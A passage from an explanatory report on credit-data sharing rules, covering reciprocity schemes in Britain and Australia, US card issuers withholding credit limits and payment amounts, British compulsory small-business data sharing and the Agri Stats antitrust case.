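A formal complaint in Britain could take a long time. SCOR's chair would write to the lender, which had 28 days to reply. If a full meeting then found a breach, the chair would write again and allow another 14 days before mediation began. Mediation had no deadline, and SCOR would ask an agency to enforce the contract only "as a very last resort". None of these steps suspended the lender's access.

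Most problems probably never reached SCOR. The agencies told the Interim Working Group that they usually got lenders to fix their data, but they did not have to tell SCOR about breaches, even ones a lender refused to fix. Outsiders therefore could not tell how many breaches there were or whether the agencies' claim was true. Agencies also have a commercial reason to be lenient, since lenders supply them with data and are also paying customers.

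The proposed process would address part of this. Agencies would still handle most first breaches privately, but they would have to report them in their annual attestations, and failing to report one would itself be a breach.

Australian signatories can report one another for breaches, but they seldom do. Firms generally report themselves first to avoid this, so the threat may be useful even though few carry it out. Members may also know little about what data the others supply, since a lender cannot easily see that a rival has left out an account unless it has the same customer.

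ARCA argued in its application that lenders would start to neglect their reciprocity obligations if nobody could enforce them. Australia has not tested this prediction by removing enforcement. The competition authority, the ACCC, renewed its approval of the enforcement provisions until 31 December 2026.

#### What a member can lose

Australia's heaviest penalty is to limit a member's access temporarily, whereas British agencies can end it. The working group's plan would create a public register of subscribers, and agencies would have to refuse shared data to any firm without a valid registration. The group ruled out fines because they are hard to enforce under contract law.

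Losing access to shared credit data could make it harder for a lender to meet its legal duty to check whether borrowers can afford their loans. The Interim Working Group replied that a suspended lender could still get information directly from applicants, but applicants have reason to leave out debts. The group reserved suspension for lenders that had ignored or lost earlier decisions.

The governing body would not suspend a credit reference agency, because the whole system depends on all three. An arbitrator could order an agency to comply, and the governing body could ask a court to enforce the order.

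The FCA asked the planners to explain which complaints would count as "straightforward" and which as "serious", and to set a time limit for each stage, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA feedback to the IWG's final report on CRGB* (2025). The new organisation, the Credit Information Governance Body, was in place by February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on approach to implementing remedies from credit information market study* (2026). In its guide *The Credit Information Governance Body (CIGB)*, the CCTA, a lenders' trade association, expects the body to govern the sharing rules and work on data quality.

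Suspension can also hurt the members that followed the rules. A lender that loses access has less reason to keep supplying records, and if it stops, the other members know less about its borrowers. This loss matters much more if the lender has 5 million accounts than if it has 5,000, so the threat of suspension is least believable against the largest contributors.

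## How members game the rules and how operators respond

A lender that wants to keep rivals away from its customers can report every account on time but leave out the one detail those rivals would most like to see. American card issuers have done this twice, first with credit limits and later with the amounts customers paid. They did it openly, and no rule required either detail when they began withholding it. Reporting to American credit bureaus is voluntary, and a lender can normally buy the pooled data whether or not it contributes.

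### Missing credit limits

Utilisation, the card balance as a share of the credit limit, determines 20 to 30 per cent of a consumer's credit score, according to *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets* (Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad, 2025). If the issuer doesn't report the limit, a scoring model can use the highest balance the customer has ever owed instead. That figure is usually lower than the limit, so the customer's utilisation looks higher than it is.

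Suppose Maria owes $2,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit and has never owed more than $2,500. Her true utilisation is 20 per cent, but a rival lender that can't see the limit and uses her highest balance instead calculates 80 per cent and concludes that she has nearly run out of credit. Her own issuer, which knows the limit, can keep her without matching the offers she would otherwise receive.

Federal Reserve economists found the gaps when they examined large samples of credit records. In the June 1999 sample, about a third of open revolving accounts, such as credit cards, had no reported limit, and about 70 per cent of consumers had at least one account with a missing limit. In *Credit Report Accuracy and Access to Credit*, Avery, Calem and Canner (2004) repeated the analysis with the June 2003 records of 301,000 people. Limits were missing on about 14 per cent of revolving accounts, which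 affected 46 per cent of consumers.

In 1999, 12 per cent of large creditors reported credit limits on fewer than one account in 20, and they were responsible for 74 per cent of the missing limits. A few lenders that specialised in risky borrowers reported limits for about 77 per cent of their safer customers but only 40 per cent of their riskier ones, who made up most of their business.

#### How the limits came back

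Regulators pressed lenders to report credit limits, and the credit bureaus threatened to restrict access to all their data for lenders that refused. Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad, who take this account from Hunt's history, write that most lenders had complied by the early 2000s. The bureaus were in effect threatening to impose a give-to-get rule over a single missing field. It is unclear how much their threat achieved, because regulators were also applying pressure.

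The remaining lenders reported credit limits only after US regulators required it in 2010, and a small number of lenders began doing so in November 2011, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Your Credit Report Stopped Showing Your Card Payments*.

Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad used this late disclosure to measure the effect of hiding the limits. They followed 1.09 million consumers and compared those whose true limits were far above the earlier estimates with those whose true limits were close to the estimates. They measured the gap as a share of the true limit. If Maria had only the one card, her gap would be (10,000 − 2,500) / 10,000, or 75 per cent.

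Scores rose by 22 points as the gap went from zero to 100 per cent, so someone like Maria would gain about 17 points. The average gap was only 17 per cent, so the average consumer gained about 4 points on top of an average score of 776. Hiding limits considerably harmed a few of these borrowers but had little effect on most.

The disclosure also moved business away from the lenders that had been hiding limits. Over the same full range, consumers opened 52 per cent fewer new cards with those lenders and 46 per cent more with others. The effects for the average consumer would have been about a sixth as large, but the shift confirms that hiding limits had protected the lenders that did it.

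### Missing payment amounts

Most borrowers with a car loan or mortgage pay the scheduled amount each month. But among card customers, about a quarter pay the minimum or close to it, a third pay the whole statement balance or more, and the rest fall in between. If a credit file shows only balances, a customer who pays in full can look the same as one who pays the minimum.

| | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
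| Last month's statement balance | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Payment | $3,000 | $100 |
| This month's statement balance | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Debt carried over | $0 | $2,900 |
| New spending, including any interest and fees | $3,000 | $100 |

The debt carried over is last month's balance minus the payment. New spending is the change in the balance plus the payment. A rival needs the payment to calculate either one accurately. With it, the rival can tell that Carla spends $36,000 a year and that Dan pays interest on a large debt. It might then offer Carla a card with generous rewards and Dan one with a low interest rate.

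Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad assume that the fees an issuer charges merchants, after it pays for rewards, come to 0.5 per cent of card spending. At that rate, Carla would earn the issuer $180 a year, with almost no risk of default.

Lenders had shared payment amounts for years at little risk, because a rival needed at least 12 monthly archives to make these calculations and the bureaus charged for each one. In 2013, TransUnion launched Trended Data, which made the calculations for its customers. Equifax and Experian had similar products by 2015. A lender could buy these products without supplying any payment amounts of its own.

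The share of card accounts reported with payment amounts peaked at 88 per cent in late 2013 and had fallen to 40 per cent by 2015, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending. The CFPB's *New report explores prevalence of actual payment information in consumer credit reporting* notes that issuers reported the amounts for nearly all their accounts or for none. By December 2022, the share in TransUnion's records was below 36 per cent. Over the same period, coverage of car loans, mortgages and personal loans rose to about 98 per cent or more.

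#### What the issuers were protecting

Payment amounts help rivals find big spenders. Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad predicted how much each account would earn from merchant fees, after rewards, over the next year. Their model explained 40 per cent of the variation between accounts without payment amounts and 61 per cent with them. Payment amounts added almost nothing to predictions of profit on car loans and personal loans, which explains why lenders kept reporting them for those loans.

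The gain in total card profit was much smaller. If a lender used payment amounts to choose the 100,000 most promising accounts, it would earn an average of $143 more per account over ten years, on top of about $5,160. The result was similar when the researchers added issuers that had stopped sharing, whose customers' later spending they had to estimate. They could not include issuers that had never shared. The issuers that stopped had more to protect, because their customers spent 31 per cent more a year than customers with the same credit score at issuers that continued. Default rates were similar, so the issuers that stopped were probably not hiding their customers' credit risk.

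The CFPB wrote to the heads of the six largest card issuers in May 2022 to ask why they did not share payment amounts with credit bureaus. The six were JPMorgan Chase, Citibank, Bank of America, Capital One, Discover and American Express, which together held 69 per cent of card balances. Two had not shared the amounts since 2012 or earlier, two more stopped in 2014, and the last two stopped in 2015.

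According to the CFPB's *Why the largest credit card companies are suppressing actual payment data*, the replies suggested that companies wanted to make it harder for competitors to offer better terms to the companies' best customers. One company objected that the bureaus were selling products based on payment amounts "without requiring data buyers to furnish it". Of the two companies that had never shared this data, one said it was not required to, and the other doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

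The six card issuers' withdrawal of payment amounts had not been reversed by early 2025. When the CFPB published its findings in February 2023, none of the six planned to start sharing the data. Federal guidelines mention credit limits but not payment amounts, though Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues findings on suppression of actual payment data* (2023) interpreted the agency as suggesting that withholding the amounts might be an unfair, deceptive or abusive practice. In January 2025, Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad still described sharing as voluntary. The CFPB now labels its findings as archived.

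By the end of 2022, about 165 million cardholders had at least one card with a balance but no payment amount on file. A customer who pays off the balance every month therefore may not benefit from doing so. The CFPB estimated that millions of people could gain at least 20 points on their credit scores if issuers reported their payments, according to American Banker's *CFPB hammers big card issuers for 'suppressing' credit reporting data*.

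#### Why one withdrawal led to others

A few issuers told the CFPB that they stopped sharing because others had, and that they did not want to be at a "competitive disadvantage". An issuer that continues to share becomes more likely to lose its best customers as its rivals withdraw, because other lenders can still identify them.

Suppose rivals send 6 million targeted offers a year, divided equally among the customers of whichever issuers still share data. Six issuers share at first, and each tolerates a different number of offers to its customers before it withdraws.

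| Issuers still sharing | Offers to each one's customers | Lowest tolerance among them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F | 1.0 million | A: 0.9 million | A withdraws |
| B, C, D, E, F | 1.2 million | B: 1.1 million | B withdraws |
| C, D, E, F | 1.5 million | C: 1.4 million | C withdraws |
| D, E, F | 2.0 million | D: 1.9 million | D withdraws |
| E, F | 3.0 million | E: 2.9 million | E withdraws |
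| F | 6.0 million | F: 10 million | F continues to share |

Only A would have left if the others had all stayed. F stays because few of its customers are worth poaching. In reality, rivals would probably send fewer offers as the data got worse, which would slow the chain of departures or stop it early.

A give-to-get rule would penalize withdrawal. Under the American system, B can leave and still buy whatever C, D, E and F report, so leaving only ends its exposure.

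Trended Data also gave all the issuers the same reason to stop at about the same time, so some might have withdrawn before seeing a rival do so. Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad believe that the new products made withholding the best policy for some issuers whatever the others did. They doubt that the issuers simply failed to coordinate, since the industry's body for coordinating reporting still does so for many other details. The CFPB did not investigate whether issuers had colluded.

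Issuers had reason to fear that sharing payment amounts would help competitors win their customers. In late 2013, consumers whose card balances were all with issuers that shared this data would have been 0.42 percentage points more likely to open a new card in a given quarter than consumers with no such balances. That is a 13 per cent increase on the usual rate of 3.22 per cent. The effect disappeared after two years, as the issuers stopped sharing the data.

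### Altered ratings in Argentina

A lender that must report a field may still be able to alter what it reports. In Argentina, banks must share the credit ratings they give borrowers through a public credit registry. Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess (2017), in *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation*, found that banks altered these ratings before competing banks could see them.

A bank may also have an honest reason to change a rating. For example, it may lower a borrower's rating after learning that two other banks consider the borrower weak. The researchers used the timing of the registry's disclosures to separate such learning from manipulation, because a bank that changes a rating before the exchange cannot be responding to what the exchange reveals.

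Banks downgraded good borrowers in the shared data when they had favourable private information about them. These firms then looked mediocre to competitors, who would make them a worse offer or none at all. This works like hiding Maria's credit limit, except that the bank enters misleading information instead of leaving the field blank.

Banks also upgraded weak borrowers that had several lenders, to stop the other lenders from rushing to get their money back. A lender has less reason to renew a loan if it expects others to pull out. *Public Information and Coordination* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied this risk using the same registry, which in 1998 began to disclose the debts and ratings of firms owing less than $200,000.

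Suppose a firm owes $50,000 to each of three banks, and one bank learns that the firm is in trouble. If that bank reports an honest rating, the other two may demand repayment and bankrupt the firm, and the first bank loses money too. A generous rating gives the first bank time to reduce its own loan or wait for the firm to recover. A firm's only lender doesn't have to worry about other banks demanding repayment.

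Good borrowers therefore looked worse than they were and some weak ones looked better, so competitors were less able to use the ratings to tell good borrowers from weak ones. Giannetti and colleagues argue that this could explain why public registries have had limited effect.

The Argentine registry was compulsory, so the study shows how banks misreport when they cannot refuse to share. It does not test whether the threat of losing access would have kept them honest. Under a give-to-get rule, a bank could stay out if reporting truthfully would harm it too much, but a bank that wanted access would have the same reasons to adjust its ratings.

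PayNet was less exposed to this problem because it collected contracts and payment histories, which leave less room for opinion than ratings do. New members' past contracts were especially hard to slant because lenders had written many of them before knowing that rivals would see them.

### Giving away some good customers

Lenders can also mislead by reporting truthfully on only some of their customers. *Entry and Strategic Information Display in Credit Markets* (Bouckaert and Degryse, 2006) describes an established lender that reveals some of its profitable borrowers to keep a new competitor away from the rest. The remaining borrowers then include a larger share of bad risks, so the newcomer no longer wants to bid for them.

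Suppose an established lender has 70 good borrowers and 30 bad ones, and a newcomer cannot tell them apart. The newcomer would earn $10 on each good borrower and lose $20 on each bad one. Lending to all 100 would earn it 70 × $10 − 30 × $20 = $100, so it enters the market and may take all 70 good customers.

If the established lender reveals 11 of its good borrowers, the newcomer takes them. The remaining 89 borrowers include 59 good ones and 30 bad ones. The newcomer would lose $10 by making an offer to all of them, so it makes no further offers. The established lender has given up 11 good customers to keep the other 59.

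| Good borrowers | Bad borrowers | Newcomer's profit from an offer to all | Good borrowers revealed to deter it | Good borrowers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | −$200 | 0 | 60 |
| 70 | 30 | $100 | 11 | 59 |
| 90 | 10 | $700 | 71 | 19 |

With 40 bad borrowers, the newcomer stays away even without the tactic. With only 10, the established lender would have to give up 71 good customers, which is hardly worthwhile. The tactic is most profitable between these extremes. An earlier version of Bouckaert and Degryse's paper similarly finds that banks strategically disclose some information when the newcomer's disadvantage is moderate.

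The theory may help explain why lenders contribute to credit registries that don't require it. It also means that voluntary sharing can reduce competition even if every record is true. A completeness rule prevents the tactic within a portfolio, because the lender must report all 70 good borrowers or none. But a lender that can choose which portfolios to report could put its most valuable customers in a separate product and leave that product out.

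American records contain several kinds of selective reporting, though none matches the theory exactly. Avery and colleagues found that 2.7 per cent of large creditors reported only accounts with payment problems. Lenders to risky borrowers were especially likely to withhold good records, presumably because a customer who has rebuilt her credit can get a cheaper loan elsewhere. In 2003, Sallie Mae, the largest provider of student loans, withheld its accounts from two of the three national bureaus.

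### Testing the remedies

In both American episodes, lenders withheld a detail that rivals valued and that no rule required them to report. The Argentine banks had to report their ratings, so they distorted them instead. Most lenders had no reason to withhold or distort details that would not help rivals poach customers, such as the monthly payments on a car loan. An operator therefore needs to know which details are commercially sensitive, and these may soon change.

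#### Naming the field

The last lenders withholding credit limits began reporting them when the field became mandatory. A mandatory field works well for limits because a limit is a fact the customer also knows, so a lender would have trouble reporting a false one. Ratings are a matter of judgement, and the Argentine banks could distort theirs even though sharing was compulsory.

Lists of required fields also go out of date. Payment amounts had been in American credit files for years before Trended Data made them valuable to rivals. Anyone drawing up a list in 2009 would have had little reason to include them, and lenders began to withdraw them about four years later.

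A general duty to report anything important might avoid this, but the US version depends on the same kind of list. US lenders must report "with integrity", which covers information whose absence would seriously mislead someone judging a borrower. The duty applies only to items that the regulator has decided meet this test and has listed in its guidelines, and the only item listed is the credit limit.

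A lender in a voluntary system can also respond to a new requirement by reporting nothing. A large card issuer is unlikely to do this, because it benefits when customers know that a missed payment will damage their credit. Lenders with less to gain may stop reporting. Most payday lenders and providers of "buy now, pay later" loans already report nothing to the American bureaus.

#### Cutting access field by field

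An operator can hide a field from any member that doesn't supply it, as British agencies do with overdraft limits. One American card issuer that had stopped sharing payment amounts told the CFPB it might start again if access became "give-to-get". But the issuers with the best customers have the least reason to agree to this.

Suppose seeing rivals' payment amounts is worth 3 to an issuer, and the rest of the credit file is worth 30. Reporting its own payment amounts costs the issuer 5 in lost customers.

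| Access rule | Issuer reports payment amounts | Issuer withholds them |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | 30 + 3 − 5 = 28 | 30 + 3 = 33 |
| Lose the withheld field | 28 | 30 |
| Lose the whole file | 28 | 0 |

Losing access to the field is not enough to make this issuer report payment amounts. It would be enough for an issuer whose disclosure loss was below 3, but such an issuer probably has few big spenders to reveal. The pool would then contain payment amounts mainly for the customers that rivals want least, which would make the field less valuable to everyone and weaken the penalty further.

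Threatening to withhold the whole file is much stronger, and may be what got issuers to report credit limits. Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad report that people in the industry no longer find such a threat credible. A bureau that cut off an issuer the size of JPMorgan Chase would lose a large customer and perhaps its records, while the other two bureaus kept both. The bureaus are unwilling even to restrict payment amounts to lenders that report them, because that would leave fewer buyers for Trended Data and set a precedent for their other products.

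#### Using outside records

A missing field is easier to detect than a missing account, since the operator can see the blank, but filling it is difficult. A borrower can show a new lender a card statement with her limit and last payment, which lets the lender assess her correctly, but she has to apply first. A rival that sends offers only to people who look promising in the credit file will never ask to see her statement.

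Outside evidence also makes it easier to catch ratings that are too high than ratings that are too low. If a bank gives a weak firm a high rating and the firm soon defaults, an auditor has grounds to ask why. But when a strong firm with a low rating repays, the bank can say that it was cautious and the firm did better than expected. Comparing banks' ratings would help for firms that borrow from several banks, but not for a good customer with only one lender, and that lender has the most private information to protect.

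#### Reducing the reason to withhold

Trended Data later went on sale in Canada and Britain, and card issuers in both countries kept reporting payment amounts. Britain has a reciprocity rule, but Canada, like the United States, does not. Both Canada and Britain restrict marketing. British lenders cannot use the shared data to find new customers, and Canadian lenders can target card offers only by area, using combined figures. Britain also caps the fees that issuers earn on card spending, so a customer like Carla is worth less to a rival.

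Three countries are too few to be conclusive, but Canada's experience suggests that restrictions on how data is used can keep a sensitive field shared without a give-to-get rule. Such restrictions disadvantage borrowers, however. When American issuers had to reveal credit limits in 2011, other lenders won customers whose creditworthiness they had previously underestimated. Fewer of those customers would have received an offer under stricter limits on marketing.

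## Firms with nothing to give and the turn to compulsory sharing

A new lender has no borrowers, so it has no records to trade for its rivals' records. It also needs those records more than an established lender does, because it has no past dealings with applicants. British consumer lenders get round the problem with a three-month grace period. But a grace period doesn't help a firm that never sells the product in question. A lender that offers only business loans, for example, will never have current accounts to report.

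### How the rule protects established firms

Suppose 100 small businesses each want a loan, and 10 of them will default. A lender earns £3,000 on each good loan and loses £40,000 on each default. If a newcomer can't tell which businesses will default and lends to them all, it earns 90 × £3,000 = £270,000 on the good loans and loses 10 × £40,000 = £400,000 on the defaults, a net loss of £130,000. If it could see their bank accounts, it might turn away eight of the ten defaulters and, by mistake, five good borrowers. It would then make 85 × £3,000 − 2 × £40,000 = £175,000.

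Without the data, the newcomer could try charging more, but it would have to earn almost £4,500 on each good loan to break even. Good borrowers' own banks can see their accounts and lend more cheaply, so these borrowers stay with their banks, and the newcomer attracts mainly businesses that their banks have refused. It therefore never builds up the records that would qualify it for access.

Established lenders can reply that they would stop contributing if newcomers could use the pool without contributing. In the first example of the earlier model, a firm gains 3 by contributing. If exempt newcomers win enough of its customers to add 4 to its disclosure loss, it loses 1 by contributing and does better to leave, unless leaving would make it lose more than 1. Each departure also makes the pool less useful to the newcomers. An established group could also easily abuse the exemption by setting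 up a new subsidiary with nothing to report.

These arguments conflict only while established firms are free to leave. If the law makes them contribute, newcomers can have early access without the pool losing their data. Britain tried this with lending to small and medium-sized businesses.

### Lending to small businesses in Britain

When the government designed the policy, the four largest banks were the main bank for over 80 per cent of small and medium-sized businesses, according to HM Treasury's review of how the law had worked, *The Small and Medium Sized Business (Credit Information) Regulations 2015* (2024). These banks ran the businesses' current accounts, so they could see money coming in and going out each month, which other lenders could not.

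In theory, SCOR's reciprocity rules excused a lender that was unable, rather than unwilling, to supply a type of data. A new bank that offered only loans and shared all its loan records should therefore have been able to see current account data. In practice, HM Treasury found, such lenders saw only "warning flags", which might show that a business's declared income did not match its account turnover, or that the business had probably borrowed too much. The lenders could not see the underlying figures or use them in their own models.

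The 2015 regulations, in force from January 2016, let the Treasury designate banks that must share data, and nine are designated. If a designated credit reference agency asks, these banks must send it loan, credit card and current account data on business customers that have agreed and have turnover below £25 million, and must update the data every month. The four designated agencies must pass the data on to any lender that is considering an application, has the business's consent and accepts the agency's standard terms.

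A lender outside the nine must agree to supply data on its own business customers within 12 months of first receiving any data. It has to supply data only on the period since then, whereas PayNet demanded every past file. A start-up can therefore use the banks' records to choose its first borrowers and begin reporting on them later.

The government exempted smaller lenders from compulsory sharing because it thought the cost of dealing with several agencies might keep them out of the market. It originally estimated that a designated bank's computer systems would cost £1.5 million. The law compelled the firms that held most of the data to share it, and a delayed give-to-get rule applied to everyone else who wanted access.

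### Whether new lending followed

HM Treasury concluded that the regulations had met their aims. It cited research by Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024), *Customer data access and fintech entry*, showing that the regulations made businesses 25 per cent more likely to start borrowing from a new lender. The researchers used the £25 million limit as a natural experiment, since businesses just above and just below it are probably similar, but only those below it had their data shared.

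*Sharing SME Cash Flow Data* (2023), a working paper on the regulations alone, uses the same cut-off. It follows 6,886 firms with turnover between £10 million and £40 million in 2016. British companies must register lenders' claims on their assets, so the register shows when a firm took a secured loan from a lender it had not used in the previous three years. Before the reform, firms just below and just above the limit took such loans at the same rate. Afterwards, those below it became almost 30 per cent more likely to take one.

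Only about 5 per cent of the firms took such a loan in a typical year, so the increase amounts to one or two extra firms in every hundred. The increase was statistically significant only for loans from non-banks. Other lenders could already see these businesses' credit histories, which suggests that the current account data caused the increase.

The increase came mainly from firms that had borrowed from one of the nine banks. Other lenders' data arrived later because of the 12-month allowance, so newcomers got their start more through compulsory sharing than through exchange, at first using the big banks' records and giving little back.

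Firms that switched to non-banks paid less interest. They mostly used the new credit to hold more cash, and the paper finds no increase in investment.

The firms in this sample are also large by small-business standards. The regulations cover 99.9 per cent of British businesses, most of which are far smaller than a firm with £10 million in turnover. Babina and colleagues find that firms with earlier lending relationships were more likely to get new loans. The evidence is much weaker for new businesses with no credit history, which the Treasury had also hoped to help.

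#### The separate effect of open banking

Babina and colleagues treat the regulations as a form of open banking, which usually means that customers can send their own bank data to other firms. Much of their other evidence concerns open banking in the usual sense, including a survey of British consumers and figures on investment in financial start-ups across many countries. The 25 per cent figure does not rely on any of that evidence. Open banking was spreading in Britain during the same years, but if firms on both sides of the £25 million limit could use it equally, comparing them removes its effect.

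Open banking also lets new lenders avoid reciprocity rules, because the customer supplies the data and the lender doesn't have to share any in return. The FCA knows of a handful of smaller lenders that rely on open banking alone. But these lenders see only the accounts an applicant agrees to share. In Babina and colleagues' model, lenders assume that applicants who refuse to share are hiding something, even if those applicants only value their privacy. Those applicants may still be better off, because more lenders enter the market and compete.

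#### A compulsory registry in Brazil

Evidence from Brazil's public credit registry also suggests that wider reporting helps borrowers find new lenders. Beck, Behr and de Freitas Oliveira, in *Information Sharing, Access to Finance, Loan Contract Design, and the Labor Market*, studied a change in the reporting threshold that brought more firms into the registry. Newly included risky firms borrowed more, mainly through new relationships with private banks. Safer firms paid lower interest, mainly because their existing lenders cut rates, presumably to keep customers that rivals could now recognise as safe.

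### Where the British regulations fell short

Most lenders that joined the British scheme by choice supply only one agency. They see only the data held by the agencies they supply, and one agency had become dominant by the Treasury's first review in 2020.

Suppose a café owes £40,000 to a designated bank, £30,000 to lender X, which reports only to agency 1, and £20,000 to lender Y, which reports only to agency 2. The café owes £90,000 in total, but a new lender would see only £70,000 through agency 1, £60,000 through agency 2 and £40,000 through either of the other two agencies. The café has no way to know which agencies hold its records.

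Lenders X and Y both fully comply with the rule but have little reason to go further, because every agency already has the nine banks' data. By joining a second agency, X would gain only what other small lenders report there, and it would have to pay for another contract and another regular file. Compulsory sharing by the big banks may therefore have weakened other lenders' incentive to share widely.

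The 2024 review found continuing inconsistencies in data quality. HM Treasury's *Commercial Credit Data Sharing Consultation and Call for Evidence* (2025) traces some of them to the file formats. Several versions are in use, and lenders differ on whether to report account turnover gross or net. Banks send their files at different times within the 30 days allowed, so one lender's figures may be weeks older than another's.

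Many older accounts are missing. The regulations did not require banks to seek consent from existing customers, so the scheme mainly covers accounts opened after 2017. Officials had expected businesses to close the older accounts faster than they did.

Other businesses drop out of the scheme when their turnover, or that of their group, passes £25 million. HM Treasury describes a company that borrowed from a very large number of lenders against assets that did not exist, and then collapsed. The agencies would have held data on all these loans if the company had stayed in the scheme.

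A larger problem is that the nine banks now make a smaller share of small-business loans. Newer and specialist banks made 60 per cent of new bank loans to small businesses by value in 2024. Their earlier share is uncertain, since the Treasury's review estimates it at 20 per cent in 2016, while its consultation puts it at about 30 per cent in 2013. The regulations can explain only part of this growth. As lending moves outside the nine, more of the pool depends on voluntary contributions.

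In May 2026, the government said it would change the law when parliamentary time allows. Under the plans in HM Treasury's *Government response* (2026), it could designate non-bank lenders, and all designated agencies would receive data from voluntary participants. The government would also include older accounts unless the business objects.

Some of the 16 organisations that responded warned that designating more lenders could discourage new ones from entering the market. Supplying every agency would require new contracts and new consent from existing customers, which a small, fast-growing lender might struggle to manage. The government has not decided whether lenders must send the data to each agency or the agencies should pass it on to one another. If the agencies passed it on, a new lender could still deal with just one.

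### Australia's mandate

In Australia, lenders could share positive data voluntarily from 2014, and a 2021 law compelled the largest banks to supply it. By 2020, 46 lenders had signed the industry's reciprocity code, but that figure doesn't show how many accounts they reported in full. The government had threatened to legislate before it did so, and a bank that expects compulsion may start sharing early to avoid a rushed change later. The lenders may therefore have signed to gain reciprocal access, because they expected a law, or for both reasons.

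The code and its enforcement provisions remained in place after the mandate. Lenders outside the largest banks still need a reason to contribute, and all members need rules on who may see which data.

### Compulsory consumer data in Britain

British consumer lenders, by contrast, already shared most of their data, but often with only one or two of the three large agencies. SCOR, the committee in charge of the rules, had done little about this, and a committee of existing members has little reason to change terms that suit them. The FCA found that SCOR was also ineffective at representing a range of views and at putting consumers' interests first.

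The working group that designed the Credit Information Governance Body, SCOR's successor, included alternative lenders, smaller credit reference agencies and consumer groups. It started in January 2024 and was provisionally given nine months, but delivered its final report in May 2025. The FCA expected the new body to be fully operational by summer 2026.

The FCA also plans to add legal duties to the industry's own rules. In its consultation paper on these duties, *CP26/7* (2026), it considered requiring every consumer lender to share data. About 1,150 firms with few loans shared nothing with any agency, and many would have had to build new systems for data they might never use. A duty only on firms that already share, or later choose to, would cover about 98 per cent of the agreements that a duty on every lender would cover, or 96 per cent by value.

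The FCA chose this narrower duty and described it as "aligned with the reciprocity principle". A firm that shares data on a credit agreement with one designated agency would have to send every designated agency all the data it holds on that agreement, at least monthly. The FCA proposes to designate three agencies. The data would include credit limits and payments made, the two details that American card issuers held back.

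According to the paper's summary, firms that share any data would have to share all of it, which would end default-only reporting for the loans covered. But the main proposal applies to each agreement on which a firm shares data, so a lender that reports only defaults might argue that it doesn't have to share data on accounts in good order.

A firm that starts sharing after the rules take effect would have six months before the full duty applied, so it could test whether the data are worth the cost. After that, it could stop sharing by giving the FCA two months' notice and, as far as practicable, leaving all the agencies at once. The FCA expects few firms to leave, because the data are valuable to them.

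| | SCOR's rules for consumer lending | 2015 regulations for business lending | FCA's 2026 proposal for consumer lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must share | Lenders that use the data | Nine banks, and other lenders that use the data | Lenders that share with any designated agency |
| Time allowed to newcomers | Three months | 12 months | Six months |
| Which agencies get the data | Those the lender chooses | All four from the nine banks, or those the lender chooses | All designated agencies |
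| Whether a lender can withdraw | Yes | Yes, except the nine banks | Yes, after two months' notice |

The FCA proposes no exemption for small firms that already share, because it expects the cost of supplying one or two more agencies to be modest. In its response, SBPP's *CP26/7* (2026), the panel that represents smaller regulated firms pointed out that the changes would affect small lenders as both contributors and users of the data.

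The consultation closed on 1 May 2026. In late May, the FCA (2026) was still considering the responses and had not made final rules.

### When reciprocity is enough

Reciprocity seems to work when the firms that hold most of the data also want each other's. A large British card issuer supplies millions of records and in return sees what its applicants owe other lenders. Firms that share voluntarily hold 98 per cent of consumer credit agreements, so the FCA can keep compulsory sharing narrow. That figure does not show how much the give-to-get rule achieved, because American lenders also report widely without such a rule.

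Exchange on equal terms fails when one side has little that the other wants. Suppose a big bank would lose five times as much by showing a new lender its current account data as it would gain from seeing the new lender's records. No version of the reciprocity rule makes that exchange attractive to the bank, and a strict version lets the bank refuse while appearing fair. HM Treasury still considers legislation necessary for this reason. Established banks profit from controlling the data, even in a market that now has many more lenders.

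Once a mandate is in place, reciprocity can bring in firms that the law doesn't cover. The Treasury can designate a few large lenders and rely on access to the shared data to attract the rest, without imposing the full cost on every start-up. But lenders supply only what the rule requires, so if it lets them report to just one agency, the others will have gaps in their data.

A lender that joined voluntarily can lose its access to the pool if it stops reporting. Under a mandate, a designated bank must report whether or not it uses the pool, so it has no commercial reason to supply better data than the regulations specify. This may contribute to the persistent faults in the British data, although the competing file formats would cause many of them anyway.

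## Competition law and the Agri Stats case

Governments sometimes force firms that withhold useful data to share it. They also use competition law to stop rivals from willingly exchanging data in ways that harm their customers or workers. In September 2023, the US government sued Agri Stats, the Indiana company that compares meat processors with one another, accusing it of running such an exchange. The government sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and six states later joined the case.

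### What processors gave and what they got

According to the complaint in the Federal Register, Agri Stats recruited all the major American chicken, pork and turkey processors. When a processor joined, a specialist spent two or three weeks fitting its accounts to Agri Stats's categories. The processor could then send its ledgers and internal reports with very little effort. A chicken company's data covered feed costs, hatching, wages and maintenance, and included the customer's name and the price for every sale.

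Agri Stats audited these figures, converted them to common measures and returned them in reports hundreds of pages long. The reports usually listed the participating companies and plants and ranked them by performance, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), which explains the government's case and the settlement that ended it. The weekly sales reports compared a processor's price for a product, such as boneless chicken breast of a given weight and packaging, with the national average and the top quarter of prices. They also calculated how much more the processor would earn by charging those prices. The data were 6 to 13 days old.

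Agri Stats also sold advice, which an executive at the pork company Smithfield summed up as "Just raise your price." Its account managers went through the figures with a processor and pointed out products or customers to consider for a price increase.

Processors could also watch one another's output. In 2009, the head of the chicken company Sanderson Farms told investors that expanding made no sense because information from Agri Stats showed that nobody else was about to do so.

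### How the exchange could raise prices

The government argued that shared data can weaken competition even if firms never agree on a price. A firm that cuts its price to win customers gains most before its rivals respond. If it expects them to notice quickly and match the cut, it has less reason to lower its price.

Suppose a processor sells 100 crates of chicken a week at $10 each, and each crate costs it $8. It makes a profit of $200 a week. If it cuts its price to $9.50, it sells 150 crates and makes $225 a week until its rivals match the cut. It then sells 100 crates a week at the lower price and makes $150.

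| What happens | Profit over 12 weeks |
|---|---|
| No price cut | $2,400 |
| Rivals match the cut after 2 weeks | $1,950 |
| Rivals match it after 8 weeks | $2,400 |
| Rivals match it after 10 weeks | $2,550 |

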